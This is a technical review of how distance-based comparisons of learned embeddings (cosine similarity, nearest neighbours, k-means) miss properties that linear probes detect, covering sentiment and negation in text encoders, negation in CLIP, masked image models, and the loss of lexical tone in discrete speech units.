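Packing arises largely because all vectors share a common component, and adding or removing such a component can change cosine similarities drastically without changing anything a model predicts. Nielsen and Grivas (2026), in *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us*, prove an extreme version of this for the output layer of a classifier. A language model or image classifier stores one vector $\mathbf{u}_y$ for each possible label or next token, and turns a hidden state into probabilities with the softmax function:

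$$p(y\mid\mathbf{h}) = \frac{e^{\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{u}_y}}{\sum_k e^{\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{u}_k}}$$

Adding the same vector $\mathbf{c}$ to every label vector multiplies the softmax numerator and every term of its denominator by $e^{\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{c}}$, which cancels. For example, the label vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2) have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Subtracting (1.5, 1.5) from both gives (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), with a similarity of −1. Adding (0, −3) to the original pair gives (2, −2) and (1, −1), with a similarity of 1. If all other label vectors shift by the same amount as the pair in each case, the three models assign identical probabilities to every input.

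Centring the label vectors on their mean removes this freedom, but Nielsen (2026), in *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations*, notes that two labels with low cosine similarity can still both be probable for the same inputs. Whether label $a$ ranks above label $b$ depends on the sign of $\mathbf{h}\cdot(\mathbf{u}_a-\mathbf{u}_b)$. Nielsen and Grivas show that the cosines between all *differences* of label vectors therefore determine which rankings a softmax classifier can produce. For a sigmoid classifier, which decides on each label separately, the cosines between the label vectors themselves determine which combinations of labels it can produce.

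These theorems concern label vectors, so they don't directly apply to a search engine that compares texts. But a related mismatch between cosine similarity and probe accuracy occurs with sentence vectors. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, compared two vectors for the same sentence: the mean of its token vectors and the vector of the special marker at the start. In ELECTRA and DeBERTa, the two were almost at right angles, yet probes did about equally well on both across a benchmark of 216 linguistic tasks. In RoBERTa, the two were close together, but their probe scores differed widely. A constant component that differs between the two kinds of vector could produce the near-right angles without affecting what a probe can read.

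### Why sentiment has a small share

Moghadasi attributes the low retrieval scores to the small share of the variance along the line through the two class means, which is 2.4% in MiniLM, 4.3% in Qwen3-Embedding-4B, 6.6% in Harrier-0.6B and 6.7% in E5-large. Moghadasi proposes that these shares are small because of contrastive training, the standard way to make text encoders. Developers collect pairs of related texts, such as questions and the passages that answer them, and train the network to give paired texts more similar vectors than unpaired ones. The texts in a pair are usually related by topic. "The kettle is wonderful" and "The kettle is awful" would pass as a good pair, so Moghadasi argues that training actively compresses the difference between them.

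Jina-v5-small allowed a partial test because users can switch it between tasks. Setting it to classification instead of retrieval raised MAP on SST-2 from 63.2 to 73.8, about half the gain from the repair on the same model. Moghadasi takes the missing half as evidence that the training objective is at fault. But the repair used 4,000 sentiment labels and the switch used none, so half the gain is a lot. The gap rose only from 0.039 to 0.043 while MAP rose by more than ten points, another sign that the gap leaves out much of what affects rankings.

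These measurements do not show that contrastive training compresses sentiment, because they do not compare the same network before and after that training. An average direction in Qwen3-Embedding-4B's 2,560 dimensions holds 0.04% of the variance, and the sentiment direction holds about 110 times that. GloVe+SIF also retrieves sentiment poorly, though it involves no contrastive training on text pairs. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, point to a cause that precedes contrastive training. Language models learn what words mean from the words around them, and opposites such as "wonderful" and "awful" appear in similar contexts. Contrastive training on topical pairs may preserve the resulting closeness between opposites more than create it.

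### Repairing the distances

Moghadasi changed the distances by training a small network, or projection head, that passes an encoder's finished vector through one hidden layer of 256 units to produce 128 numbers. Training on the 4,000 labelled sentences pulled together the outputs for sentences with the same polarity and pushed those with different polarity apart. This took seconds on an ordinary processor and left the encoder unchanged, so a shop could apply such a head to vectors it has already stored.

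The head raised MAP by 9.8 to 26.0 points, with the largest gain for Qwen3-Embedding-4B. The sentiment direction's share of the variance rose to between 85.5% and 96.7%. Probe accuracy changed much less, improving by 1.4 to 5.8 points for the ten newer encoders and falling slightly for MiniLM. This is expected if the vectors already contained the information and the head mainly gave it more weight.

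Most of the variance that now encodes sentiment previously encoded other information. On STS-B, which tests how well cosine similarities agree with human ratings of similarity in meaning, E5-large fell from 87.7 to 47.0, and the three encoders tested lost 38 to 41 points. Concatenating the head's output with the original vector reduced the loss to between 2.4 and 12.0 points. Both parts have length 1, so the cosine similarity of the combined vectors is the average of the two separate similarities. Topic and sentiment then both affect the ranking, and a developer can shift the balance by scaling one part.

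Moghadasi did not test simpler repairs, such as stretching the vectors along the probe's direction, which was enough in the thousand-dimensional example. Other properties may also need only a few directions. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) reports that people's preferences in deliberation data are linearly accessible from a frozen sentence encoder through a projection onto about 20 dimensions.

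### A sentence and its negation

Negation reverses a sentence's meaning while barely changing its wording, which makes it a severe test for cosine similarity. Cao took pairs of sentences with human similarity ratings and used a rule-based tool to negate the first sentence of each pair. When raters considered a pair very dissimilar, the first sentence was closer to its own negation than to its partner in 99.27% of cases, which is the right order for a search by topic. When raters judged a pair nearly equivalent, the negation should have been farther away than the paraphrase, but it was closer in more than a fifth of cases. With one encoder, "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" had a similarity of 0.88 to a headline reporting the same finding and 0.96 to its own negation.

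Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, argues that comparisons like this one confuse differences in meaning with differences in wording. Writers usually negate a sentence by changing a word or two, but they paraphrase it by replacing most of the words. In Frias's material, natural reversals shared about 72% of their vocabulary with the original, and full paraphrases shared about 6%. An encoder that measured only shared wording would place the reversal closer to the original every time, and so would one that registered negation but gave wording more weight.

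To separate meaning from wording, Frias wrote four variants of each starting sentence. Two agreed with it and two contradicted it, and each pair had one variant with similar wording and one with different wording. Frias tested nine encoder configurations on two tasks, comparing similarly worded reversals with differently worded agreements. In 13 of the 18 comparisons, the AUROC was exactly 0, meaning that every reversal was closer to the starting sentence than every agreement. With the amount of shared wording held constant, the scores ranged from 0.440 to 0.815. When reversals and paraphrases both shared most of their words with the original, the two strongest encoders separated them with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90.

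Holding the wording constant removes nuisance variation, as a minimal pair does in an ABX test. The better encoders therefore register negation in their distances, but differences in wording hide this in ordinary collections of text. Each cell of Frias's design has only ten pairs per task, labeled by a single annotator, so the scores of individual encoders are uncertain. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) also found large differences between models when it compared negated sentences with lightly altered ones. One model separated the two almost completely. With FastText, an older method, the negated sentences were closer to the original than the altered ones were, and longer sentences made the separation harder.

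### A consistent direction with little effect on rankings

CLIP, a widely used image-text model, uses separate networks to turn images and text into vectors in the same space. A search for "no dog" ranks images by how similar their vectors are to the phrase's vector. Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, found that CLIP ranks images almost identically for phrases such as "a dog" and "no dog", with an average rank correlation of 0.94 across object categories. In the negated searches, an image without the object ranked above an image containing it only 11.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

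Yet the text vectors do contain negation. Subtracting the vector for "X" from the vector for "not X" gives similar directions for different objects (average cosine 0.62), and ranking images along this direction alone tends to place those without the object ahead of those with it (AUROC 0.70). *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found such a direction by training a linear probe to tell captions from their negations, then used the probe's weights to shift text vectors towards negation.

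Alshehri and colleagues explain the weak effect by splitting the query vector in two. One part, $\mathbf{t}_{\text{span}}$, is a combination of the vectors for the objects mentioned, and the remainder, $\mathbf{t}_\perp$, lies at right angles to them. The similarity to an image vector $\mathbf{v}$ is then the sum of two scores:

$$\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{t} = \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{t}_{\text{span}} + \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{t}_\perp$$

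If the first score varies much more from image to image than the second, it determines nearly every ranking. Multiplying the second part by a growing factor raised the AUROC for "not X" from 12% to about 66%. Like enlarging a weak class direction, this works because the direction is correct and only its variance is too small. Scaling failed for "neither A nor B" because the remainder pointed towards images that contain both objects, which is a separate problem from low variance.

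*The Sound of Absence* (2026) reports a similar result for two audio-language models, in which a negated query is at least as close to its affirmative version as to a paraphrase. In one, WAVE-7B, two queries that differ only in which sound is negated have a similarity of 0.90. A probe that detects negated captions may likewise detect only that a caption contains a negation, not what the negation applies to.

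### Teaching encoders about opposites

Developers can also make negation more prominent by training on it. Truong and colleagues used a language model to write negated and hedged versions of 31,000 sentences, then trained an encoder to keep "I will probably go to school" close to "I will go to school" and to push "I will not go to school" away. The similarity between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39.

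The NevIR benchmark pairs two contrasting queries with two documents and counts a success only if the encoder ranks the documents correctly for both queries. Random guessing gives 25%, but an encoder that ignores negation tends to prefer the same document both times and so fails. The original encoder scored 8.1% and the retrained one 40.6%. Retraining lowered the general retrieval score from 43.1 to 35.8 and the clustering score from 43.7 to 36.9, and these drops grew with the amount of training.

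Cao's method reweights the dimensions of an embedding without changing the encoder. It measures how much each dimension helps place paraphrases closer than negations, and gives the helpful dimensions more weight. Across eight encoders, average accuracy at picking the paraphrase over the negation rose from 77.3% to 81.9%, while agreement with human similarity ratings fell by about one point. On a harder test that combines negation with antonyms, using 200 training examples raised accuracy by 14.5 points. Users can apply the weights when negation matters and use the original vectors otherwise.

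Retraining does not always work. Alshehri and colleagues tested five versions of CLIP that other researchers had trained to handle negation or word order, and images without the object still scored higher only 9% to 19% of the time.

### Search, deduplication and retrieval-augmented generation

*Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested whether putting the required opinion in the query solves the problem. Its queries combined a claim with an instruction to find arguments for or against it. Of the arguments Qwen3-Embedding-8B retrieved, 39.7% were about the right claim but took the wrong side. The instruction had little effect, as deleting its stance word, such as "supporting", changed the similarity to a wrong-sided argument by 0.036 on average.

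Training the model on pairs of opposing arguments cut the share of results on the wrong side to 2%, but the model then returned more arguments that took the right stance on the wrong claim. Their share rose from 5.6% to 12.9% on one validation set. Sparacino and colleagues reduced this side effect by also training on off-topic arguments and on artificial opposing arguments that reuse most of the original's wording. But the same training made the two smaller encoders they tested much less sensitive to stance.

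A retrieval-augmented system passes such results to a language model, which may well identify which side each argument takes but cannot use arguments that the search left out. If four of ten results argue for the wrong side, the answer can draw on only six arguments for the right side, even when the collection contains more.

Deduplication can do more lasting damage because the program discards a text before anyone reads it. Frias tested a filter from the LangChain software library that removes a document if its cosine similarity to another is above 0.95. Depending on the encoder, the filter dropped 20% to 90% of the documents that contradicted the one it kept. Frias also audited a program meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. It missed all 56 altered instructions because its similarity threshold was 0.60 and none scored below 0.83. One alteration changed "withhold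 the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.9608.

Choosing a better threshold helped little. At five commonly used thresholds, no encoder exceeded a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on both classes) of 0.70, and the median was 0.525, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The best threshold depended on how much wording the two texts shared. Frias tried to correct for this by adding the amount of shared wording as a second input. The two inputs together scored 0.750 on the material used for fitting but 0.533 on texts written separately.

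Many search systems re-sort the first results with a second model, called a reranker. This is usually a cross-encoder, which reads the query and a document together instead of compressing each into a vector in advance. In *Reproducing NevIR*, van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025) found that only cross-encoders and language models that rank a whole list at once performed reasonably well on two tests of negation. Sparacino and colleagues had less success with stance. An off-the-shelf reranker reduced the share of wrong-sided arguments in the original Qwen encoder's results only from 39.7% to 38.5%. When it re-sorted the retrained encoder's results, that share rose from 2% to 35.3%.

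A more dependable option is to handle the logic outside the similarity calculation. For "an umbrella and no person", Alshehri and colleagues use unmodified CLIP to score the umbrella and the person separately, then reverse the person score and combine the two. Reversing the score for a single object ranked images without it first 88.7% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the ordinary query. The method requires queries that a program can split into parts, and they tested it on one or two objects at a time.

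## Nearest neighbours in image models, and the effect of removing or rescaling dimensions

In Moghadasi's comparison, only the probe had labels. Image-model researchers often avoid this imbalance by giving a linear probe and a nearest-neighbour classifier the same labelled images and testing both on the same new ones. Only the probe can use the labels to learn how much weight to give each direction, so if the nearest-neighbour classifier is much less accurate, the likely cause is the distances rather than a lack of labels.

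Vanyan, Barseghyan and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Local Representations of Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, traced one such gap to a specific set of dimensions. They tested five image transformers on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs. They divided each photograph into small squares, called patches, and the task was to predict what each patch mostly shows, such as road, building or car. They call the task few-shot because the training set has only 72 photographs, but these yield about 450,000 labelled patches.

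The neighbour classifier gives each patch the label of the closest training patch. The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), the average over classes of a ratio. For each class, the ratio is the area where the predicted and true labels are both that class, divided by the area where at least one of them is. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | What it learned from | Nearest neighbour | Linear probe |
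|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised transformer | Image labels | 0.310 | 0.330 |
| DINO | Matching different views of an image | 0.345 | 0.383 |
| DINOv2 | Matching views and hidden patches, with far more images | 0.496 | 0.590 |
| MAE | Reconstructing hidden patches | 0.058 | 0.375 |
| SimMIM | Reconstructing hidden patches | 0.075 | 0.156 |

A masked autoencoder (MAE) is a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of images. Its probe score nearly equals DINO's, but its neighbour score is about a sixth of DINO's. After even slight blurring or noise, MAE's neighbour classifier gave every patch the same label, usually vegetation or sky.

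### Removing the largest dimensions

Vanyan and colleagues calculated the variance of each of the 768 dimensions. The variances were fairly even in DINO and the supervised model, but in MAE and SimMIM a few dimensions had very high variance and many had almost none.

On Cityscapes, deleting MAE's 10 highest-variance dimensions raised its neighbour score from 0.058 to 0.170, and deleting 200 raised it to 0.295, close to the supervised model's score. The probe's score fell only when more than 200 were deleted, although those 200 held nearly all the variance. On ADE20K, a dataset of more varied scenes, deleting 200 dimensions raised the neighbour score from 0.006 to 0.043 but lowered the probe's from 0.066 to 0.056.

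In the earlier example of two long streaks, nearest neighbours still worked because only one nuisance dimension was large. MAE's neighbour score kept improving until 200 dimensions had been removed, so MAE has many large dimensions. Even 450,000 patches are probably too few to fill a space with that many dimensions.

MAE's linear probe also used batch normalisation, which the nearest-neighbour evaluation did not. Batch normalisation subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation before the linear layer. It improved the probe's score by a factor of 2.5, which implies a score of about 0.15 without it. Without normalisation, gradient descent may take a very long time to find the large weights required for small dimensions.

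When Vanyan and colleagues applied the same normalisation before the neighbour search, MAE's neighbour score improved almost as much as it had from deleting 200 dimensions. The neighbour score is about 0.29 and the probe score 0.375 when both methods use rescaled vectors, and 0.058 and 0.15 when neither does. The gap in the table is much larger because it compares a probe on rescaled vectors with neighbours on the original ones. For SimMIM, however, rescaling improved the neighbour score but made the probe considerably worse.

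### What the large dimensions contain

MAE's large dimensions are mostly the same across datasets. Of the 200 that Vanyan and colleagues identified on Cityscapes, 196 were also among the top 200 on ADE20K and 192 on a collection of satellite images.

Vanyan and colleagues tested whether these dimensions identify particular objects. They altered satellite images slightly, then searched for the original of each patch that showed an object. With light noise, the search nearly always succeeded for most models. For MAE it succeeded only 40% to 50% of the time, and the wrong matches were mostly patches of background. With these dimensions deleted, MAE's results were near perfect for small changes, and only DINO did better overall.

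Another possibility was that the 200 large dimensions describe the whole scene. A regression used a single central patch to predict how much of the image was road, buildings and vegetation. It explained 68% of the variance with all 768 dimensions and 67% without the 200 large ones. The 200 large dimensions alone explained 55%, compared with about 65% for a random 200. The large dimensions contain information about the scene, but the other dimensions contain it too.

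The last test used MAE's decoder, which turns vectors back into pixels. Setting the 200 large dimensions to zero raised the reconstruction error from 0.163 to 0.199, and Vanyan and colleagues conclude that these dimensions store pixel-level details. But setting the 200 *lowest*-variance dimensions to zero raised the error to 1.173, so the decoder seems to depend much more on dimensions that barely affect distances. This second result may exaggerate their importance, because a dimension that hardly varies can still have an average far from zero, and the decoder may rely on that constant. Vanyan and colleagues do not explain why the large dimensions have such high variance.

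### How the training task affects distances

During training, MAE hides 75% of an image's patches, encodes the rest, and uses a decoder to predict the missing pixels from the encoder's output. The loss is the squared error of those pixels, so it never compares the vectors of two images. The decoder's first layer is linear and can enlarge or shrink any direction. Training therefore does little to make the directions that distinguish a car from a road larger than the rest.

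DINO instead receives differently cropped and coloured versions of the same image and learns to give them matching outputs. This discourages differences that come only from cropping or colour. It affects patches indirectly, because the matching applies to an output for the whole image.

Hjelkrem-Tan, Aasan and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations*, identified one kind of nuisance variation that masked training adds. In models that learn from hidden patches, some of the largest principal components mainly encode a patch's horizontal or vertical position in the image. These components respond in much the same way to artificial noise images that contain no objects. DINO and a supervised model did not show this pattern. Position is useful in masked training because it helps a network work out which patch is missing.

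Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues then suppressed the components that responded alike to photographs and noise, which requires no labels. They tested the result only with methods that use the vectors directly, because a trained classifier could hide the problem by learning to ignore these components. On ADE20K, MAE's neighbour score rose from 11.9 to 12.7 out of 100, and no model gained a full point. DINO scored 21.2 without any correction. Position therefore explains little of MAE's deficit. DINOv2 also has strong positional components, yet its neighbour score on Cityscapes was good, so a large nuisance component doesn't necessarily ruin the neighbour ranking.

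Suppressing too much also lowers performance. On a test of finding the main object in a photograph, MAE scored 72.1 when Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues suppressed only the components least affected by image content, and 62.9 when they suppressed most components to some degree.

Comparisons between published models cannot isolate the effect of the training task, because the models also differ in other ways. *Masked Swingers* (Fuller, Lowe and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by training MAE and modified versions of it with the same architecture, images and amount of computation. Training uses two versions of each image, with different distortions and hidden patches. In ordinary MAE, the decoder receives a summary vector from the version it is reconstructing. In one modification, Half-Swingers, half the reconstructions use the other version's summary instead, so the summary has to record what the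 two versions have in common.

After the longest training runs, a linear probe classified ImageNet photographs with 65.0% accuracy for MAE and 63.9% for Half-Swingers. Nearest-neighbour accuracy was 4.2 percentage points higher for Half-Swingers, so the two tests ranked the models in opposite orders. Fuller and colleagues had given every dimension equal variance before the neighbour search, so a few high-variance dimensions cannot explain the difference.

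A second modification, Full-Swingers, always uses the other version's summary. Its neighbour accuracy fell from 39.2% to 11.7% when both versions of an image had the same distortions and differed only in their hidden patches. After the whole network was trained further on labelled images, this same model reached 82.0% accuracy, the best result in that comparison. The network was therefore a very good starting point for a classifier, even though its original distances were a poor guide to which photographs were similar.

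### Where neighbours and probes agree

For DINO and the supervised model, the neighbour scores on Cityscapes were within 0.04 of the probe scores. Deleting the highest-variance dimensions from either model's features did not improve the neighbour scores or, up to a point, lower them. When the variance is spread fairly evenly and the classes are well separated, a probe's learned weights add little over comparing distances directly.

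The two tests can also rank models in nearly the same order even when their scores differ. Lowe, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, trained masked image models to predict eleven kinds of target, from raw pixels to combinations of hidden layers. On ADE20K, neighbour scores ranged from 8.8 to 22.1 and linear-probe scores from 12.8 to 26.6. The same models scored best and worst on both tests. The two rankings differ only by three swaps between adjacent places, and their rank correlation is 0.97.

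The version trained on pixels, as MAE is, scored 13.6 with nearest neighbours and 17.7 with a probe, a much smaller gap than Vanyan and colleagues found for MAE on the same dataset. Training on pixels therefore does not always produce a tenfold gap. The size of the gap also depends on the model, the amount of labelled data and the details of the test.

Astruc, Gonthier and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is More*, compared ways of choosing satellite images for training. They report that neighbour results "largely agree with linear probing". With the DINOv2 training method, models trained on any of the three selections they tested scored higher on both tests than models trained on the full archive. Where the two tests disagree, the differences are smaller. For one radar model, using matching optical images to choose the training images lowered the neighbour score by 0.5 points but raised the probe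 score by 0.7. Astruc and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences, because they could do only a few training runs.

*Domain-Specific Self-Supervised Learning for Cuneiform Sign Representation* (2026) found the same ranking, with a large gap. Niaz, Alper and colleagues trained a masked autoencoder (MAE) on 940,602 images of signs from cuneiform, the wedge-shaped writing of ancient Mesopotamia. They tested how well it recognised 218 signs, compared with an MAE trained on ordinary photographs.

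| Model | Ten nearest neighbours | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| MAE trained on photographs | 7.8% | 25.2% |
| MAE trained on cuneiform | 16.3% | 43.7% |

A researcher would choose the cuneiform model using either test. But a scholar who used its vectors to look up similar signs would get much worse results than the probe score suggests. As in the Cityscapes study, the probe included batch normalisation, while the neighbour search only scaled each vector to length 1. This difference may explain some of the gap between the two scores.

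### Corrections for text models

Researchers had found oversized dimensions in language models before Vanyan and colleagues described them in MAE. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) showed in *All Bark and No Bite* that a few "rogue" dimensions, often only one to three, dominate cosine similarity in models such as BERT and GPT-2, but are not the dimensions that matter most to the models' behaviour. They proposed correcting for this with standardisation, which rescales each dimension as batch normalisation does.

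Standardisation helps only if the excess variance lies along individual dimensions. This is true in the two-streak example, so standardisation works as well as whitening there. Rotating that example by 45 degrees leaves all distances unchanged but gives both dimensions the same variance. Standardisation then divides both by the same number, so ABX accuracy stays at 50%.

Removing principal components avoids this problem because they are the directions of greatest variance, at any angle. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2018) proposed subtracting the average word vector and then removing the few largest components, about one for every hundred dimensions. In the two-streak example, removing the largest component leaves only the class dimension and raises ABX accuracy from 50% to 95%. In the thousand-dimensional example, however, the largest component is the class difference, so removing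 it would reduce both the distance test and the probe to chance accuracy.

Whitening keeps every direction but gives them all equal variance. In *SimCSE* (2021), Gao, Yao and Chen compared sentence vectors on seven tests of agreement with human similarity ratings. Whitening raised BERT's average score from 56.7 to 66.3, where 100 means perfect agreement. But in *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024), Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu reported lower classification accuracy after whitening.

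These corrections were most useful for models like BERT, whose training did not involve comparing sentence vectors. Gao and colleagues trained BERT contrastively on unlabelled sentences and reached 76.3 on the same seven tests, ten points more than whitening. None of the three corrections can isolate one property, such as sentiment. Doing so usually requires labels, as with Moghadasi's projection head.

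### Neighbour tests on rescaled vectors

Standardisation remains common in tests of image models, but researchers apply it at different steps. Fuller and colleagues standardise every dimension using the training images, scale the vectors to length 1 and then search for neighbours. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) describes standardising image vectors before fitting a linear probe, but compares images with text by ordinary cosine similarity. Astruc and colleagues search for neighbours using either the original vectors or vectors of length 1, whichever works better on validation data. *DINO-KNN* (2026), a method for labelling the parts of an image, also searches among altered patch features, which it calls "debiased".

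Neighbour tests are attractive partly because they examine a representation without fitting anything to it. This is less true after standardisation, because the test then measures distances in a space that the researcher has rescaled, though it still uses no labels to decide which vectors are close. For MAE on Cityscapes, rescaling raised the neighbour score from 0.058 to nearly 0.3. A photo search that uses the original vectors would perform in line with the lower score, even if the published score was the higher one.

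Developers can avoid this mismatch by standardising the stored vectors and every query with the same means and standard deviations. They also have to choose which images to calculate these statistics from. A dimension that varies little among street photographs may vary widely among satellite images, so the same two pictures can be near neighbours under one set of statistics and far apart under another.

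## Clustering speech representations: how lexical tone is lost

When a speech system keeps only each frame's k-means cluster number, no later step can recover a difference that the clustering discarded. By contrast, if a photo search ranks images badly, its developers can rescale the stored vectors and try again.

Researchers call these cluster numbers discrete speech units. A language model predicts the next item from a fixed vocabulary, so it can process units much as it processes words, and developers can mix them with text. Units also take up very little space. HuBERT produces 50 vectors of 768 numbers for each second of speech. *Estimating the Completeness of Discrete Speech Units* (Yeh and Tang, 2024) puts each vector at 24,576 bits and a unit from a vocabulary of 1,024 at 10 bits. Small vocabularies make language modelling easier, so developers often use 50 to 2,000 clusters.

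### Why k-means separates the largest differences first

k-means looks for the $k$ centres $\mathbf{c}_1, \dots, \mathbf{c}_k$ that minimise the total squared distance from each frame vector $\mathbf{h}_t$ to its nearest centre:

$$J = \sum_{t} \min_{j}\,\lVert \mathbf{h}_t - \mathbf{c}_j \rVert^2$$

Giving two equally large groups separate centres reduces the total squared error in proportion to the squared distance between their means, so the reduction is a hundred times as large when the groups are ten times as far apart.

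K-means separates small differences only after it has divided the large ones finely. Suppose the vectors fill a box evenly, tone varies along its one short side, and the other sides are ten times as long. Cutting a side of length $L$ into $m$ equal parts leaves an average squared error of $L^2/(12m^2)$ along it. Cutting the short side in two halves the number of clusters available for dividing the long sides. If all clusters are boxes of equal size, cutting the short side starts to reduce the total error at about 20 clusters with one long side, 270 with two and 3,600 with three. The units can therefore fail to distinguish a property even when the vocabulary is large.

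### Mandarin and Yorùbá tones before and after clustering

In a tone language, changing a syllable's pitch can change the word. The Mandarin syllable "ma" means "mother" with a high, flat pitch, "hemp" with a rising one, "horse" with one that dips and rises, and "scold" with a falling one. Yorùbá, a language of Nigeria and neighbouring countries, has three tones that differ mainly in pitch height. Depending on its tones, "ogun" can mean "war", "inheritance", "twenty" or "medicine".

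Earlier researchers had found that Chinese speech synthesised from discrete units could have the right syllables but the wrong tones. Osakuade and King (2024), in *Do Discrete Self-Supervised Representations of Speech Capture Tone Distinctions?*, tested whether clustering was responsible. They used 170 hours of Mandarin from 400 speakers and 93 hours of Yorùbá from one speaker. An LSTM (a small network that reads a sequence step by step) predicted each vowel's identity or tone from either the original frame vectors or the cluster numbers.

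Grouping the representations from a Mandarin version of HuBERT into 200 clusters lowered the F1 score for tone from 0.79 to 0.49, and the score for vowels from 0.99 to 0.86. In Yorùbá, with a multilingual model, both scores fell by 0.37, from 0.89 to 0.52 for tone and from 0.97 to 0.60 for vowels, so clustering did not appear to be especially bad for tone.

Osakuade and King also compared the unit sequences directly by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one vowel's sequence into another's. In Mandarin, recordings of the same vowel had similar sequences, but recordings with the same tone did not have more similar sequences than recordings with different tones.

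Osakuade and King's follow-up, *Lexical Tone is Hard to Quantize* (2026), gave the probe the centre of each frame's cluster instead of the cluster's number. Both identify the same cluster, so they contain the same information. But similar clusters have nearby centres, so the probe does not have to learn the meaning of every number separately. The study used 500 clusters, the same two speech collections, the Mandarin HuBERT and a HuBERT model for African languages. It also tested several alternatives to k-means. The scores are F1 averaged over classes, weighted by class frequency.

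| Representation | Mandarin vowels | Mandarin tone | Yorùbá vowels | Yorùbá tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original frame vectors | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| k-means, 500 clusters | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| k-means on vowel averages | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Neural quantiser, 500 codes | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Residual neural quantiser, 4 × 125 codes | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
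| Residual k-means, 50 + 450 codes | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

The first two rows use the same network, recordings and type of probe, so the drop in the Mandarin tone score from 0.94 to 0.70 measures how much tone information a step based purely on distances discards or makes harder to read. A developer who probed only the original vectors would see 0.94 and might expect the units to preserve tone well.

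The drop is more informative than the scores, which depend heavily on the set-up. For example, the tone probe on the original vectors of the same Mandarin model scored 0.79 in the 2024 study and 0.94 in the 2026 study.

The score for Mandarin tone rises slowly as clusters are added, to 0.80 with 1,000 clusters and 0.87 with 5,000, and is still below 0.94 with 10,000. The 2024 study distinguished five Mandarin vowels and five tone labels, which makes only 25 combinations. Many of the 500 clusters must therefore represent differences other than vowel and tone, such as consonants, neighbouring sounds and speakers.

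Speaker differences may also help explain why clustering loses more tone information in Mandarin than in Yorùbá, since the Mandarin recordings have 400 speakers and the Yorùbá recordings have one. Osakuade and King instead point to the tones themselves. Yorùbá tones are fairly level within a vowel, while Mandarin tones change pitch and are more affected by neighbouring tones.

### Subtracting the speech sound and clustering again

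Residual k-means is meant to help clustering capture tone by first removing the larger differences between speech sounds. It averages the frame vectors within each phone, or individual speech sound, and clusters these averages into 50 groups, roughly the number of distinct sounds in each language. It then subtracts the centre of the phone's group from every frame in that phone and clusters the remainders into 450 groups. If the first step captures most of the difference between speech sounds, tone makes up a larger share of what is left.

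This raised the tone score from 0.70 to 0.79 in Mandarin and from 0.77 to 0.83 in Yorùbá, the best Yorùbá result for any method with 500 codes. But the method needs the boundaries between phones, which Osakuade and King obtained by aligning the recordings with transcripts. When transcripts are unavailable, they suggest using segments of fixed length or segments discovered automatically.

Neural quantisers, which need no boundaries, learn a set of codes from which a decoder can reconstruct the original vectors. A residual version uses further sets of codes to represent the error left by the previous ones. With four sets of 125 codes, the residual version scored 0.82 for Mandarin tone, the best among the methods with 500 codes. For Yorùbá tone it scored 0.76, slightly below ordinary k-means.

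These layered methods have an advantage in the comparison because they use more than one code per frame. Four codes from sets of 125 take 28 bits, while one code from a set of 500 takes 9. Ordinary k-means with 5,000 clusters takes just over 12 bits and scores 0.87 on Mandarin tone, better than any method in the table. Residual k-means needs its first code only once per phone, so it takes between 9 and 10 bits per frame, about the same as ordinary k-means with 1,000 clusters, which scored 0.80. For Mandarin, then, residual clustering reduces the vocabulary size but doesn't preserve more tone information for the same number of bits.

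Subtracting a centre also doesn't remove all information about the speech sound. Yeh and Tang clustered English HuBERT vectors into 1,024 groups, subtracted each frame's centre, and trained networks on the remainders. These networks had a phone error rate of 8.3%, compared with 7.3% for the original vectors and 23.4% for the centres alone. Their average error in estimating pitch was 41.7 Hz, compared with 41.0 Hz for the original vectors and 72.9 Hz for the centres. Subtraction shrinks the distances between speech sounds enough to change the next clustering, but a probe can still distinguish the sounds.

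### Whether tone really has a small share of the variance

To explain their results, Osakuade and King say that phonetic differences have much higher variance than tonal ones and so dominate the clustering. They infer this difference in variance from the probe scores and do not measure it. The Encoding Probe could be used to measure it, but Shen and colleagues applied the probe to audiobooks in English, which does not use pitch to distinguish words as tone languages do, and they grouped pitch with other acoustic measurements.

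Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* that a few directions dominate the variance of frame vectors. Six trained speech models scored between almost 0 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1 that roughly measures the fraction of dimensions used evenly. This fits the explanation, although it does not show that tone lies outside the dominant directions.

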